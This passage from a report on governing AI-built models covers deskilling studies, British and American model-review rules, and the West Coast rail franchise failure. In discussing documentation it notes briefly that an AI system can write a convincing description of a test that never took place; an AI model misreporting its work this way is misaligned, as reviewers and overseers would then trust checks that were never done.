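|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. The Norwegian finding of no deskilling is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs roughly from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of two, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish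 one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The evidence on beginners includes a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding how the library works.

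The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about two-thirds, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the ability a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while they worked, typically three rather than one, and had to fix them themselves.

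They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
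| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the people who asked only about concepts learned much more than those who delegated everything, and took just two and a half minutes longer. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, which suggests that people have to think about the code to learn from it.

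The trial lasted about an hour, covered a single library and tested people straight afterwards, so it cannot show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, which need even less from the user than a chat assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments on learning. AI often improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and the result depends heavily on how they use it. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

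### Consultants doing data science

A 2024 trial, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, is closer to modelling. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) data science problems outside their usual work. Each of the 487 who finished did two of three tasks: cleaning data with Python code, answering questions about statistics and machine learning, and building a model to predict football results. Some had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and training in using it, while the others had training in finding help on the web. The researchers compared both groups with 44 BCG data scientists, who worked without AI.

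On the coding task, the consultants with AI scored 49 percentage points higher than those without and did about as well as the data scientists. On the prediction task, where they had to choose a method themselves, they beat the other consultants but were well behind the data scientists. Everyone then answered five technical questions without AI, and the two groups of consultants did equally well. The AI users had therefore done much better work without learning any more or less than the others, which makes this weaker evidence of harm than the programming trial.

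The AI users also became more confident that GPT-4 could solve problems that it could not. A consultant can hand in code as good as a data scientist's without being able to check it, which is awkward for managers. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to evaluate such work.

### From doctors and programmers to modellers

None of these experiments followed professional modellers over time, so applying them to modelling is partly guesswork. Colonoscopy requires a trained eye for moving images, whereas a model reviewer can reread a formula. The Polish result is probably most relevant to routine checking, where attention drifts, such as approving the tenth AI-built spreadsheet of the week. It provides little evidence about whether an experienced modeller would forget how to choose a model's structure.

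The programming trial is a better guide, because a reviewer also has to read code and find faults in it. But the programmers could learn from error messages. A model with the wrong structure usually runs without producing one, so a beginner has to learn about such mistakes from a mentor or from seeing later how the forecast turned out. Handing the code to AI could therefore do less harm in modelling, since coding was never the main way to learn about structure. It could also do more harm, if junior analysts used to notice problems during the slow work of building. For example, an analyst who types in a rate of 54 calls an hour has time to wonder whether the rate is the same every hour.

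AI can also give modellers more practice. An analyst who used to build one version of a model in a week could now compare five and learn how much the choice of structure matters. This would be the improvement Alderson has in mind, if the analyst thinks about why the versions differ.

An organisation may have trouble telling which of these is happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that current ways of tracking AI use are much better at showing how people apply the skills they already have than whether newcomers are gaining any. An agency can count the models its junior analysts deliver, but that count doesn't show whether they could have built one without AI.

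### Evidence that AI can help people learn

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Some programmers use AI to support their practice and others use it to replace practice, but their AI-assisted work can look the same. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with the competitions admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a replacement. An employer could similarly ask job applicants to build or criticise a small model without AI.

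*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do. About 37% described work previously beyond their reach, and some described learning new skills. But people can misjudge what AI does for them. Alderson cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they had finished 20% faster.

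### Skills that can be dropped safely

Losing some skills does little harm. Few analysts today could work out a regression by hand, and this doesn't make their models worse. Shen and Tamkin cite accounting software, which moved people from calculation to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They also expect that remembering the exact syntax of functions will matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI system or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes.

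Hand calculation was safe to drop because a calculator gets the sum right every time, and because people still learned enough arithmetic to notice an answer that was ten times too big. Similarly, nobody working out Erlang C needs to calculate 9^10 ÷ 10! on paper when a short program gives the same answer every time. But people still need to know that a phone line is a queue, and that waits climb steeply as staff approach full capacity, because otherwise nobody would think of using the formula.

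Writing formulas and code is a harder case. AI does it well and automatic tests catch many of its errors, so an experienced modeller could probably give up most of it without much harm. A beginner may need to do it for a while to learn how the parts of a model fit together, even if the job never requires it again. Schools teach arithmetic for much the same reason, even though children will always have calculators. As AI improves, experts will be able to give up more skills, but beginners may not be able to skip as many.

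### When the modellers leave

Staff reductions at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, removed 63 employees who had been working on AI. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* reports this finding from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS, including models that help decide which tax returns to audit.

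The agency lost the skill of those 63 people because they left, not because their abilities had declined. They worked on AI and not necessarily on decision models, so the figure does not measure a loss of modellers. It does show how quickly an organisation can lose specialists for reasons other than deskilling.

Reliance on AI could lead to the same result more gradually, if an agency sees that AI can build its models and stops replacing the modellers who leave. Suppose it has 12 modellers, two leave each year, and a recruit takes four years to become a competent reviewer. Three years after it stops recruiting, the agency still has six experienced modellers and may not see a problem. If it starts recruiting again then, the recruits will be ready at the end of year seven, a year after the last of the original team leaves. They will also have had fewer and fewer people to learn from.

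FedTech suggests that AI can help fill the gaps left by departing staff if agencies prepare properly and keep people involved. That may well be true of routine work, including much of the testing of models. AI helps less when the people who left were the ones who could judge whether its work was good enough.

### Ways of keeping the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that was not feasible, giving them practice on a simulator. For modellers, the equivalent is to build some models without AI. This need not take much extra time, because an independent rebuild is already one of the best ways to check a model. If staff rebuild one in ten important models from their specifications without AI, they get practice while checking those models.

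The evidence for this is indirect. People without AI learned more in the programming trial, and the Norwegian doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. Neither result shows how often modellers need to practise, though beginners probably need more practice than experts. On other projects, modellers could write down a structure and a rough answer first, then ask the AI to build its own version and explain the differences. Similar ways of working were associated with high scores in the programming trial.

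Rotating staff through review would show them more kinds of model than they could build themselves. The Government Analysis Function already asks team leaders to give analysts time for peer review and to make clear that it is part of their job. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most critical models. These arrangements are mainly meant to catch errors and share good practice. Reading other people's models may not be enough to preserve modelling skill. In the programming trial, the groups with and without AI differed least in reading code and most in finding errors, which suggests that people learn to find faults partly by making and fixing their own.

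DESNZ, the British energy department, trains people on what the Government Analysis Function calls a "purposefully sabotaged model". The exercise is part of regular online sessions open to staff across government and partner organisations. Participants also join a network that helps review models in areas where lead analysts lack such support. A sabotaged model is a kind of simulator, and Bainbridge thought even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. But DESNZ uses the exercise to introduce people to its quality assurance logbook, so it may teach the procedure better than it teaches fault-finding. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

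To test whether the sessions improve reviewing, the department could give participants another sabotaged model six months later and compare their results with those of colleagues still waiting to attend. The new model should contain different kinds of fault from the first. Nobody can train people for an unforeseen fault, as Bainbridge pointed out, but people can practise general ways of working out what has gone wrong.

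## What official rules require, and whether procedure can replace skill

Official rules on models in Britain and the United States call for a competent reviewer, but most of their detail covers who does which job, what they record and who signs. Procedural governance means controlling models through roles, sign-offs, logs, checklists, inventories and required documents. It appeals to organisations short of modellers because they can adopt a set of forms in a few weeks, while a recruit may need years to become a good reviewer.

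### Four roles in British government

The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book divides every piece of analysis among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts the result. The analyst designs it, carries it out and tests it. The assurer, or reviewer, goes over those tests, adds more where necessary and reports errors. The approver decides whether the checking was good enough. On a small job one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

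That rule is a "shall", which the book uses for requirements that apply in all circumstances. The advice on reviewers' ability is weaker: they "should" be independent, skilled and competent, and a team can depart from a "should" if it explains why. If the method changes halfway through, the reviewer "may need to" consider whether they are still qualified to check it. An analyst who is the only person to check their own spreadsheet therefore breaks a rule, while a department that picks a reviewer who cannot follow the spreadsheet only has to give its reasons. The difference is understandable, since judging a reviewer's competence takes some skill, while anyone can see whether two names on a form are the same.

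The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that expert reviewers can be hard to find. It suggests creating a central team, forming a network of analysts, pairing with another department, or paying the Government Actuary's Department, an academic or a contractor. A department remains accountable for any work it buys in. The central team at HM Revenue and Customs reviews only a sample of the most critical models, so the rest depend on reviewers found in other ways.

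Checking should be proportionate to the risk, which combines how likely an error is with how much harm it would do. More checking is needed when the analysis is complex, the method is new, or a decision relies heavily on one model. For a simple analysis, one suitable expert may be enough. A complex analysis that has already had many internal checks may need an outside review. If the risk is still high, the team should add checks or consider dropping the analysis. If the team runs out of time, it should record what it did not check.

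The principle is sound, because nobody should spend months reviewing a model that barely affects a decision. But someone has to judge how likely an error is before the review starts, and that can take as much skill as the review. The phone-line spreadsheet from earlier has one short formula, so an administrator would probably call it simple and ask for a light check. A modeller would recognise that the spreadsheet describes a queue and ask for a closer check.

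AI makes this judgement harder. The AQuA Book allows confidence in a new method to grow as people test it repeatedly. That works for a model a department runs every year. But if staff ask an AI system for a new model each time, 20 good results are some evidence about the AI system and much weaker evidence about the 21st model, which may have a structure that nobody has tested.

### Readable code that nobody on the team understands

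For black box models, the Government Analysis Function puts more weight on the design and on domain experts who can judge whether the outputs make sense. It also suggests automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. Passages in its guidance differ on whether this advice fits a readable model that AI wrote but nobody on the team can follow.

The book defines a black box by workings that are not "visible, easily understood, or succinctly explained". A 1,500-line R script should not count as one, although an official who cannot read code might say it meets that definition. Elsewhere the book contrasts black boxes with "traditionally coded models", and an R script is ordinary code whoever or whatever wrote it. The test should be whether a competent person could follow the model, because a team that lacks such a person can find one.

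Calling a model a black box can excuse an agency from having it read, even when someone could read it. The spreadsheet on home visits to prevent falls, for example, mistakenly counted a hospital stay for every fall prevented. If the agency treated it as a black box, it might show the £1.2 million saving to a specialist falls nurse. She might think the figure high, or be pleased that someone had finally put a value on her work. Someone who read the formula could find the mistake in minutes.

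If the agency treats the model as ordinary code, the government's guidance on code applies, including its advice on structure, version control, testing and peer review. The analyst also has to document the approach so that the reviewer can understand it. Even when someone reads the model itself, domain experts should still look at its outputs.

One individual has overall accountability for each of the four roles, so an AI system cannot hold one. An official who asks an AI system for a model is presumably both commissioner and analyst, which the rules allow, and a colleague must act as reviewer. Suppose the colleague pastes the code into the same AI system, asks whether it is correct and signs the form. This meets the rule on separation because two people have signed, even though the same AI system wrote and checked the code.

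### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank supervisors emphasise skill more in their guidance. For 15 years their main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle is effective challenge, or critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

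Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they are separate from the people who built the model and if the bank pays them for good reviews. To be competent, they need the technical knowledge and modelling skills that the Federal Reserve and OCC call "necessary" for proper analysis and critique. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers. A bank can show that its reviewers have influence by citing cases in which a review led it to change a model or how it used one. Any organisation could apply this test, which is harder to satisfy than a request for signatures.

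The supervisors also explained why a bank cannot leave challenging a model to the people who use it. Users tend to question the parts that affect their own results, and are less likely to object when an error favours them. So the director who had promised the £1.2 million saving would be a poor critic of the falls spreadsheet, even if they understood it well.

A footnote in SR 11-7 allowed smaller banks to rely on models from outside suppliers without employing technical developers of their own. These banks still had to choose models and variables that suited their business and make sure they were appropriate for their intended use, which required judgement about models.

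On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The three agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, but not simple arithmetic |
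| Who provides effective challenge | Objective, informed parties | Objective experts |
| Modelling skill | "Necessary" for analysis and critique | Enables analysis, critique and sound judgement |
| Independence | Judged by actions and outcomes | Enough to stay objective, with rigour more important than structure |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Status | Banks should keep their policies consistent with it | No criticism for non-compliance alone |

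Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. A bank could therefore place its reviewers in the same division as its model builders, provided the reviewers remained objective and thorough. The change is smaller than it looks, because the supervisors had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself. The change also fits the evidence on finding errors, since a separate reporting line does not help anyone notice a missing risk group.

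Rigour is harder to inspect than structure, because an examiner can read an organisation chart in a minute but has to understand the model fairly well to tell a rigorous review from a superficial one. If supervisors rely less on structure, they need more modelling skill of their own.

The new guidance drops the word "necessary" from its wording on skill, but it calls the people who provide the challenge "experts" rather than "informed parties". On balance, it calls for at least as much expertise as the old guidance but carries less force. The agencies say it contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or makes its practices unsafe or unsound. Supervisors might therefore not criticize a bank for lacking a competent reviewer until a bad model had put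 the bank in danger.

### Whether the bank guidance covers a model that AI wrote

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the exclusion leaves bankers to work out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

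One of these questions is whether the guidance covers a conventional model written by an excluded tool. Suppose a bank asks Claude for a regression that forecasts how many mortgage borrowers will fall behind on their payments. The regression applies statistical theory to data to produce an estimate, so it fits the definition of a model if it is complex enough. The guidance applies to traditional statistical models and has no separate rule for AI-written code, so it is most naturally read as covering the regression but not Claude. This interpretation is less certain if an AI agent stays involved, for example by rewriting the regression every month or adjusting the forecasts before anyone sees them.

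The exclusion of simple arithmetic may matter more for AI-built models. If a bank had commissioned the phone-line spreadsheet, its single division would probably have counted as simple arithmetic and fallen outside the guidance. A correct version, using queueing theory, would have been much more likely to count as a model. The faulty version would not have been reviewed because it lacked the theory it needed. SR 11-7 had a wider definition and warned that spreadsheets people build for themselves are particularly prone to model risk. AI allows many more people to build them. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect banks to decide for themselves, as part of their general risk management, what controls such tools need.

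In the April bulletin announcing the new guidance, the OCC (2026) wrote that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. The request was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners had meanwhile begun asking banks how they used AI in areas such as lending, and were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. The FDIC has since published its own request for information, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a review of technology examinations. The joint request on model risk seems not to have appeared by early December 2026.

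The nearest thing to an official answer is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's own examiners published on 4 November. The title is the federal government's new name for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the document the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Another firm's commentary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that banks do not have to assess themselves against it.

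The framework sets a stricter standard for human reviewers than its legal status would suggest. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what an AI system does, and clicking an approval button may not count as oversight. Capacity is a useful addition to the older list of incentives, competence and influence, because a reviewer who receives five times as many models as before may have all three and still lack the time to check them.

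The OCC wants controls to depend on the harm a failure could do rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, it says a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than an advanced system that only helps staff with internal drafting. A bank could easily misapply this to an AI system that writes a lending model, because the system is helping with internal drafting but the model may go on to influence thousands of loans. Under the OCC's principle, the bank should classify the work by what the finished model will decide. It would help to follow a suggestion in the framework, reported by Mayer Brown, that something approved for internal research may need further review before anyone bases a decision on it.

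### What wider AI rules ask of an overseer

American federal agencies must also follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people who operate such AI enough training to interpret its output and act on it properly, and must provide suitable human oversight. They had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place.

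The European Union's AI Act has a similar duty for "high-risk" AI. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, in many cases until as late as December 2027, so an organisation should check which date now applies to it.

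Neither text sets a test of competence. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that legal duties of human oversight may codify vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight. Both sets of rules were also written for AI systems, so they may not cover a model that an AI system built. For example, a spreadsheet that an AI system wrote is probably not an AI system itself, although it could affect just as many people.

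### The case for procedure

A checklist works the same way for every model, whoever is on duty, while expert attention varies much more. A written instruction to compare every fixed number with its source would have helped the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment who missed the wrong spending limit. An administrator can do many such checks at low cost, leaving modellers more time for the questions only they can answer.

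Procedure can also help with omissions, the errors people are worst at noticing. A required box on a form makes an omission visible as a blank. If the benefits office's form had asked how calls varied by hour, even someone who knew nothing about queues would have had to look up the hourly figures or leave the box empty.

However, someone who knew about queues would have had to write that question. Procedure lets other people reuse a modeller's skill, which is probably its greatest value, but it covers only what the modeller foresaw. A form for queueing models would not help an administrator who didn't realise that a phone line was a queue and picked the form for budgets.

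Procedure can also help a small number of skilled reviewers find more faults. Suppose an agency receives 200 AI-built models a year, 20 of them seriously faulty, and has enough modellers to review 40 closely. A close review catches 60% of the faulty models. If the agency picks the 40 at random, about four will be faulty and the modellers will catch two or three. If it picks them using a short questionnaire, and 12 of the 40 are faulty as a result, the modellers will catch about seven. The questionnaire roughly triples the number of faults found, but without the modellers the agency would have only a list of suspicious models.

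Rules also protect reviewers. Under SR 11-7, a bank should not use a model with significant faults, except under very tight constraints, until it has fixed them. A junior reviewer can cite such a rule when a senior manager presses for a quick answer. Effective challenge depends on incentives, influence and competence, and procedure can supply much of the first two. It can create incentives by separating reviewers from builders, and influence by giving reviewers the power to stop a model. It can also require competence and help people acquire it, but it cannot supply competence that a reviewer lacks at the time of the review.

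### Checking the controls instead of the work

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument against relying on procedure in *The Audit Society* (1997). As companies grew, auditors could no longer check every transaction, so they took samples and increasingly examined companies' own systems for preventing errors. Power called this the "control of control". Each step saved money and made sense at the time, but an auditor could end up confirming that a system of checks existed without learning much about the quality of the work. Organisations also adapted by producing whatever auditors could easily inspect.

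Guidance on models has the same layers. Under SR 26-2, a bank's internal auditors check whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but would not normally repeat the validation of a model. The AQuA Book sets out four roles. The approver likewise looks mainly at the evidence of checking, the commissioner confirms that the work meets the need, and usually only the analyst and the reviewer go through the calculation. If the analyst is an official who cannot read code and gets the model from an AI system, only the reviewer is left to go through it. If the reviewer cannot follow it either, all four people can do what the forms require without anyone having understood the model.

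Indirect checks can still be useful despite Power's argument. An auditor who looks at the system and then picks three models for an independent rebuild has examined some of the work directly. The rebuilds would also show whether the bank's own reviews could be trusted. But they require modelling skill, and an audit team with no modellers will tend to leave them out.

Because AI can now write the paperwork, a full set of documents is weaker evidence that anyone on the team understands the model. An assumptions log used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about the assumptions, since it was hard to write one otherwise. In the Estima trial, the AI tool produced a technical report as well as the code. The OCC prepared its November framework with AI help, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text. There is nothing wrong with using AI this way, and an AI-written log may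 well be clearer and more complete than one from a busy analyst.

An agency can respond by asking for evidence that is harder to produce without understanding the model. A reviewer could ask the analyst to explain the main assumptions in person, without the AI, and say what would happen if each one were wrong. Test results should come with a script that anyone can rerun, because an AI system can write a convincing description of a test that never took place. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter to banks in its district, called for documents detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. An organisation could check whether its documents meet this standard by giving them to a modeller from another team and asking them to rebuild the model.

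### An audit of AI at the American tax agency

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported on five high-impact uses of AI at the agency. Only one of the five had documents describing how staff had tested the data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers told the auditors that staff had checked the quality of the data and whether it suited the purpose. The managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made written procedures a priority.

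The audit is good evidence of a weakness in control. Nobody outside the team can confirm or repeat the checks, and if the people who did them leave, their successors will not know what they looked at. That is a realistic concern at the IRS, which has lost AI staff. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the Government Accountability Office found the agency also had no plan to address gaps in its AI skills.

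The missing documents do not show that the data were bad or that any of the four systems gave wrong answers, because staff may have checked them well and written nothing down. The fifth system's paperwork does not show that its data were suitable either, because staff can carefully document a poor test. The inspector general warned that a lack of written procedures could lead to inaccurate or biased results, but this is not a finding that it did. Five cases are also too few to say much about the agency's other uses of AI, which numbered more than a hundred.

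The inspector general recommended standard procedures for assessing data and a record of whether the data suit each use. The IRS agreed and said it had done so. It also agreed to complete the required impact assessments for its high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after the deadline in M-25-21. These are sensible changes, and auditors will probably find more documents next time, but they might still not learn whether the models have improved.

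Suppose one of the systems selects tax returns for audit and was trained on the results of past audits. Staff could check that the records were complete, contained no duplicates and matched the original files, and document all of it properly. But the IRS does not normally choose whom to audit at random. If it had mostly audited restaurants and builders, the system would have learned a lot about them and little about dentists. It might then keep recommending restaurants, and any underpaid tax found there would seem to confirm its choices.

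To find this fault, someone has to ask, as a modeller would, how the returns got into the data. The IRS could then audit a few hundred returns chosen at random and compare the results with the system's predictions. Once a modeller had thought of that test, the agency could require it every year as a standard procedure.

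## Two failures of model review in British government

People built the models behind two well-documented failures in British government, but AI-built models could contain the same faults. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, and in 2023 the Department for Education published school funding allocations that would have cost £370 million more than its budget. The cases are useful because official inquiries set out which checks staff had made and which were missing.

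### The West Coast loan model

The company that runs a rail franchise usually has little money of its own and a limited claim on its owner's money. If revenue falls short, the company may become insolvent and leave the government to find another operator. This was a serious risk for the West Coast contract because it was to last more than 13 years. The Department for Transport decided that if a bid was risky, it would ask the bidder's owner to promise a subordinated loan, which the franchise could draw on in bad times and would repay only after its other debts.

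To work out the size of each loan, officials used the GDP Resilience Model. Analysts had built it for another purpose, to design a mechanism that changed the franchise's payments to the government when GDP, the size of the national economy, differed from the forecast. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes the method that the department promised bidders it would follow:

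1. Adjust the bid's revenue and costs where they look unrealistic.
2. Run the adjusted figures through 500 scenarios for the economy and count how often the franchise defaults.
3. If it defaults too often, add a loan and run the model again, increasing the loan until the share of defaults is acceptable.

The limit was 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 scenarios, but the final guidance to bidders did not include it. Bidders never saw the model either, because the project team knew it was not designed for sizing loans and feared a legal challenge if they released it. Instead, the team gave bidders a one-page table called the Ready Reckoner, which could give a different loan size from the model. In June 2012, an early run of the model put Virgin's loan at about £90 million, while the table gave £72 million.

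Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, was chief executive of the energy company Centrica. He was not a complete outsider, since he sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bidders, but his findings are harsh.

### Two errors in the loan figures

The model took in revenue and costs in each future year's prices and converted them to 2010 prices for its calculations. The loan figures were therefore also in 2010 prices, but officials read them as ordinary cash amounts. With inflation of 3% a year, for example, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £134 million in 2020 prices. Ernst & Young, the accountants who tested the model for the inquiry, found that this mistake alone had understated the loans by nearly 50%.

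The other error concerned how closely rail revenue follows the economy. The model used an elasticity of 1.4, meaning that a 1% fall in GDP reduces revenue by about 1.4%. That figure came from a newer edition of a forecasting handbook, but the department told bidders that it would adjust their revenue using 1.8, from an older edition.

This seemingly small difference matters a great deal to a business with thin profits. Suppose a franchise expects revenue of £1 billion and costs of £950 million, and GDP turns out 5% lower than forecast. Revenue falls by about £69 million if the elasticity is 1.4 and by about £88 million if it is 1.8. If costs stay the same and the government gives no compensation, the franchise loses £19 million in the first case and £38 million in the second.

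Ernst & Young estimated that if the model had used 1.8, some of the loans would have been two or three times as large as those the department requested. With the loans it did request, the franchise could have defaulted in about 30% of scenarios instead of 4.4%. Someone in the department had noted in an internal paper, probably from January 2012, that a stronger link between GDP and demand would require larger loans than bidders were likely to provide.

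### A committee that chose its own figures

After the early run, the department's technical adviser, Atkins, recommended further adjustments to the bids. These adjustments reduced Virgin's loan to zero in both the model and the table. Fourteen officials met on 27 June to settle the figures. They asked Virgin for £40 million and its rival First for £140 million on top of the £60 million of loan and equity already in First's bid.

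Neither figure followed from the published method. The committee had raised Virgin's loan and lowered First's. Officials later gave Laidlaw differing accounts of their reasons. They had discussed whether a bigger loan would drive First out of the competition. They had also discussed whether every bidder should provide a minimum amount, although the department had told at least one bidder that there was no minimum. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the guidance that committed them to using the model.

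In August the department announced that First had won. Virgin went to court, and on 3 October the government cancelled the competition because of flaws in how it had set the loans. Correcting the two technical errors would not have saved the competition, since the committee had departed from the model's results anyway. Laidlaw took no view on whether a sound process would have produced a different winner.

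He did not calculate the cost of the failure, and the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) left that to a later examination. Maria Eagle, the opposition's transport spokesperson, told the Financial Times (2012) that tens of millions of pounds of public money had been wasted, but this was not an official total. To keep the trains running, the department gave Virgin a two-year extension, according to *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012).

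### Who could have stopped it

The analysts who built the model seem to have thought they only had to supply figures and that someone else would check whether the results made sense. Some officials remembered internal reviews of the model, but Laidlaw found no documents about them and no record of a model audit. The department had lost experienced staff during spending cuts. It had used outside financial advisers on most earlier franchises, but this time it hired them only for one narrow task.

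Other advisers noticed parts of the problem but had no power to change the decision. Atkins raised concerns about the solvency tests and the loans at least three times. Two days after the committee met, a partner at the law firm Eversheds learned that the committee had used its discretion, and recalled that the guidance required a model. She told the project leader this, sent him a copy of the guidance and spoke to the department's lawyers. According to her notes, the lawyers were clear that nobody would revisit the decision, though the lawyers remembered a more low-key conversation. None of them appears to have formally taken the concern to senior officials. Papers for the minister later stated, wrongly, that the loans kept the risk of default at 4.4%.

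Official reviewers had more authority but looked at other parts of the process. In May and June, internal auditors examined the committee that was about to set the loans and concluded that its controls operated effectively. In July, a separate government team rated the competition "green" without considering how the department had calculated the loans, and senior officials relied heavily on that rating. Laidlaw suspected that officials had expected the additional process to reduce the risk, but replacing commercial judgement with process may have increased it.

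### Which checks would have helped

Requiring every sum of money in the model to show its price year might have prevented the inflation error, because anyone who read the loan figure would have seen that it was in 2010 prices.

A clerk could have found the conflict over elasticity by comparing the model with the guidance, but would also have found a third figure, 1.25, in the franchise agreement. The Department for Transport's *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report* shows that this figure was consistent with the model because it related to the 1.4. Only someone who understood the model would have seen that the 1.25 was harmless and that the conflict with the guidance could double the loans.

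It would also have taken a skilled reviewer to judge whether a model built to set payments was suitable for deciding the size of loans. A rule could at least have made somebody ask. The energy department now has such a rule, which requires a new sign-off when staff use a model for a new purpose.

Spotting the committee's mistake required no modelling skill. A mandatory check of its decision against the published guidance would have revealed it, and the Eversheds partner noticed it from memory. But she lacked the standing to get the decision reopened, and bank supervisors consider such standing part of effective challenge. The West Coast competition therefore needed simple checks and a skilled reviewer with enough authority to make officials listen. Laidlaw recommended formal quality assurance for models, including audits, and a review of the Department for Transport's skills. In response,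 the department promised the right mix of professional skills, in-house and, where necessary, from outside advisers.

### The Macpherson review and the first AQuA Book

The West Coast failure prompted a wider review of how departments checked their models. Britain's two most senior civil servants ordered the review in October 2012, according to HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models*. Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, led it and published his final report in March 2013.

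Macpherson found that checking varied significantly between and within departments. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), he found pockets of good practice and made eight recommendations for spreading it. He published a list of "business-critical" models across government and gave criteria for identifying them. Such models include those that drive essential funding decisions and those in which an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage.

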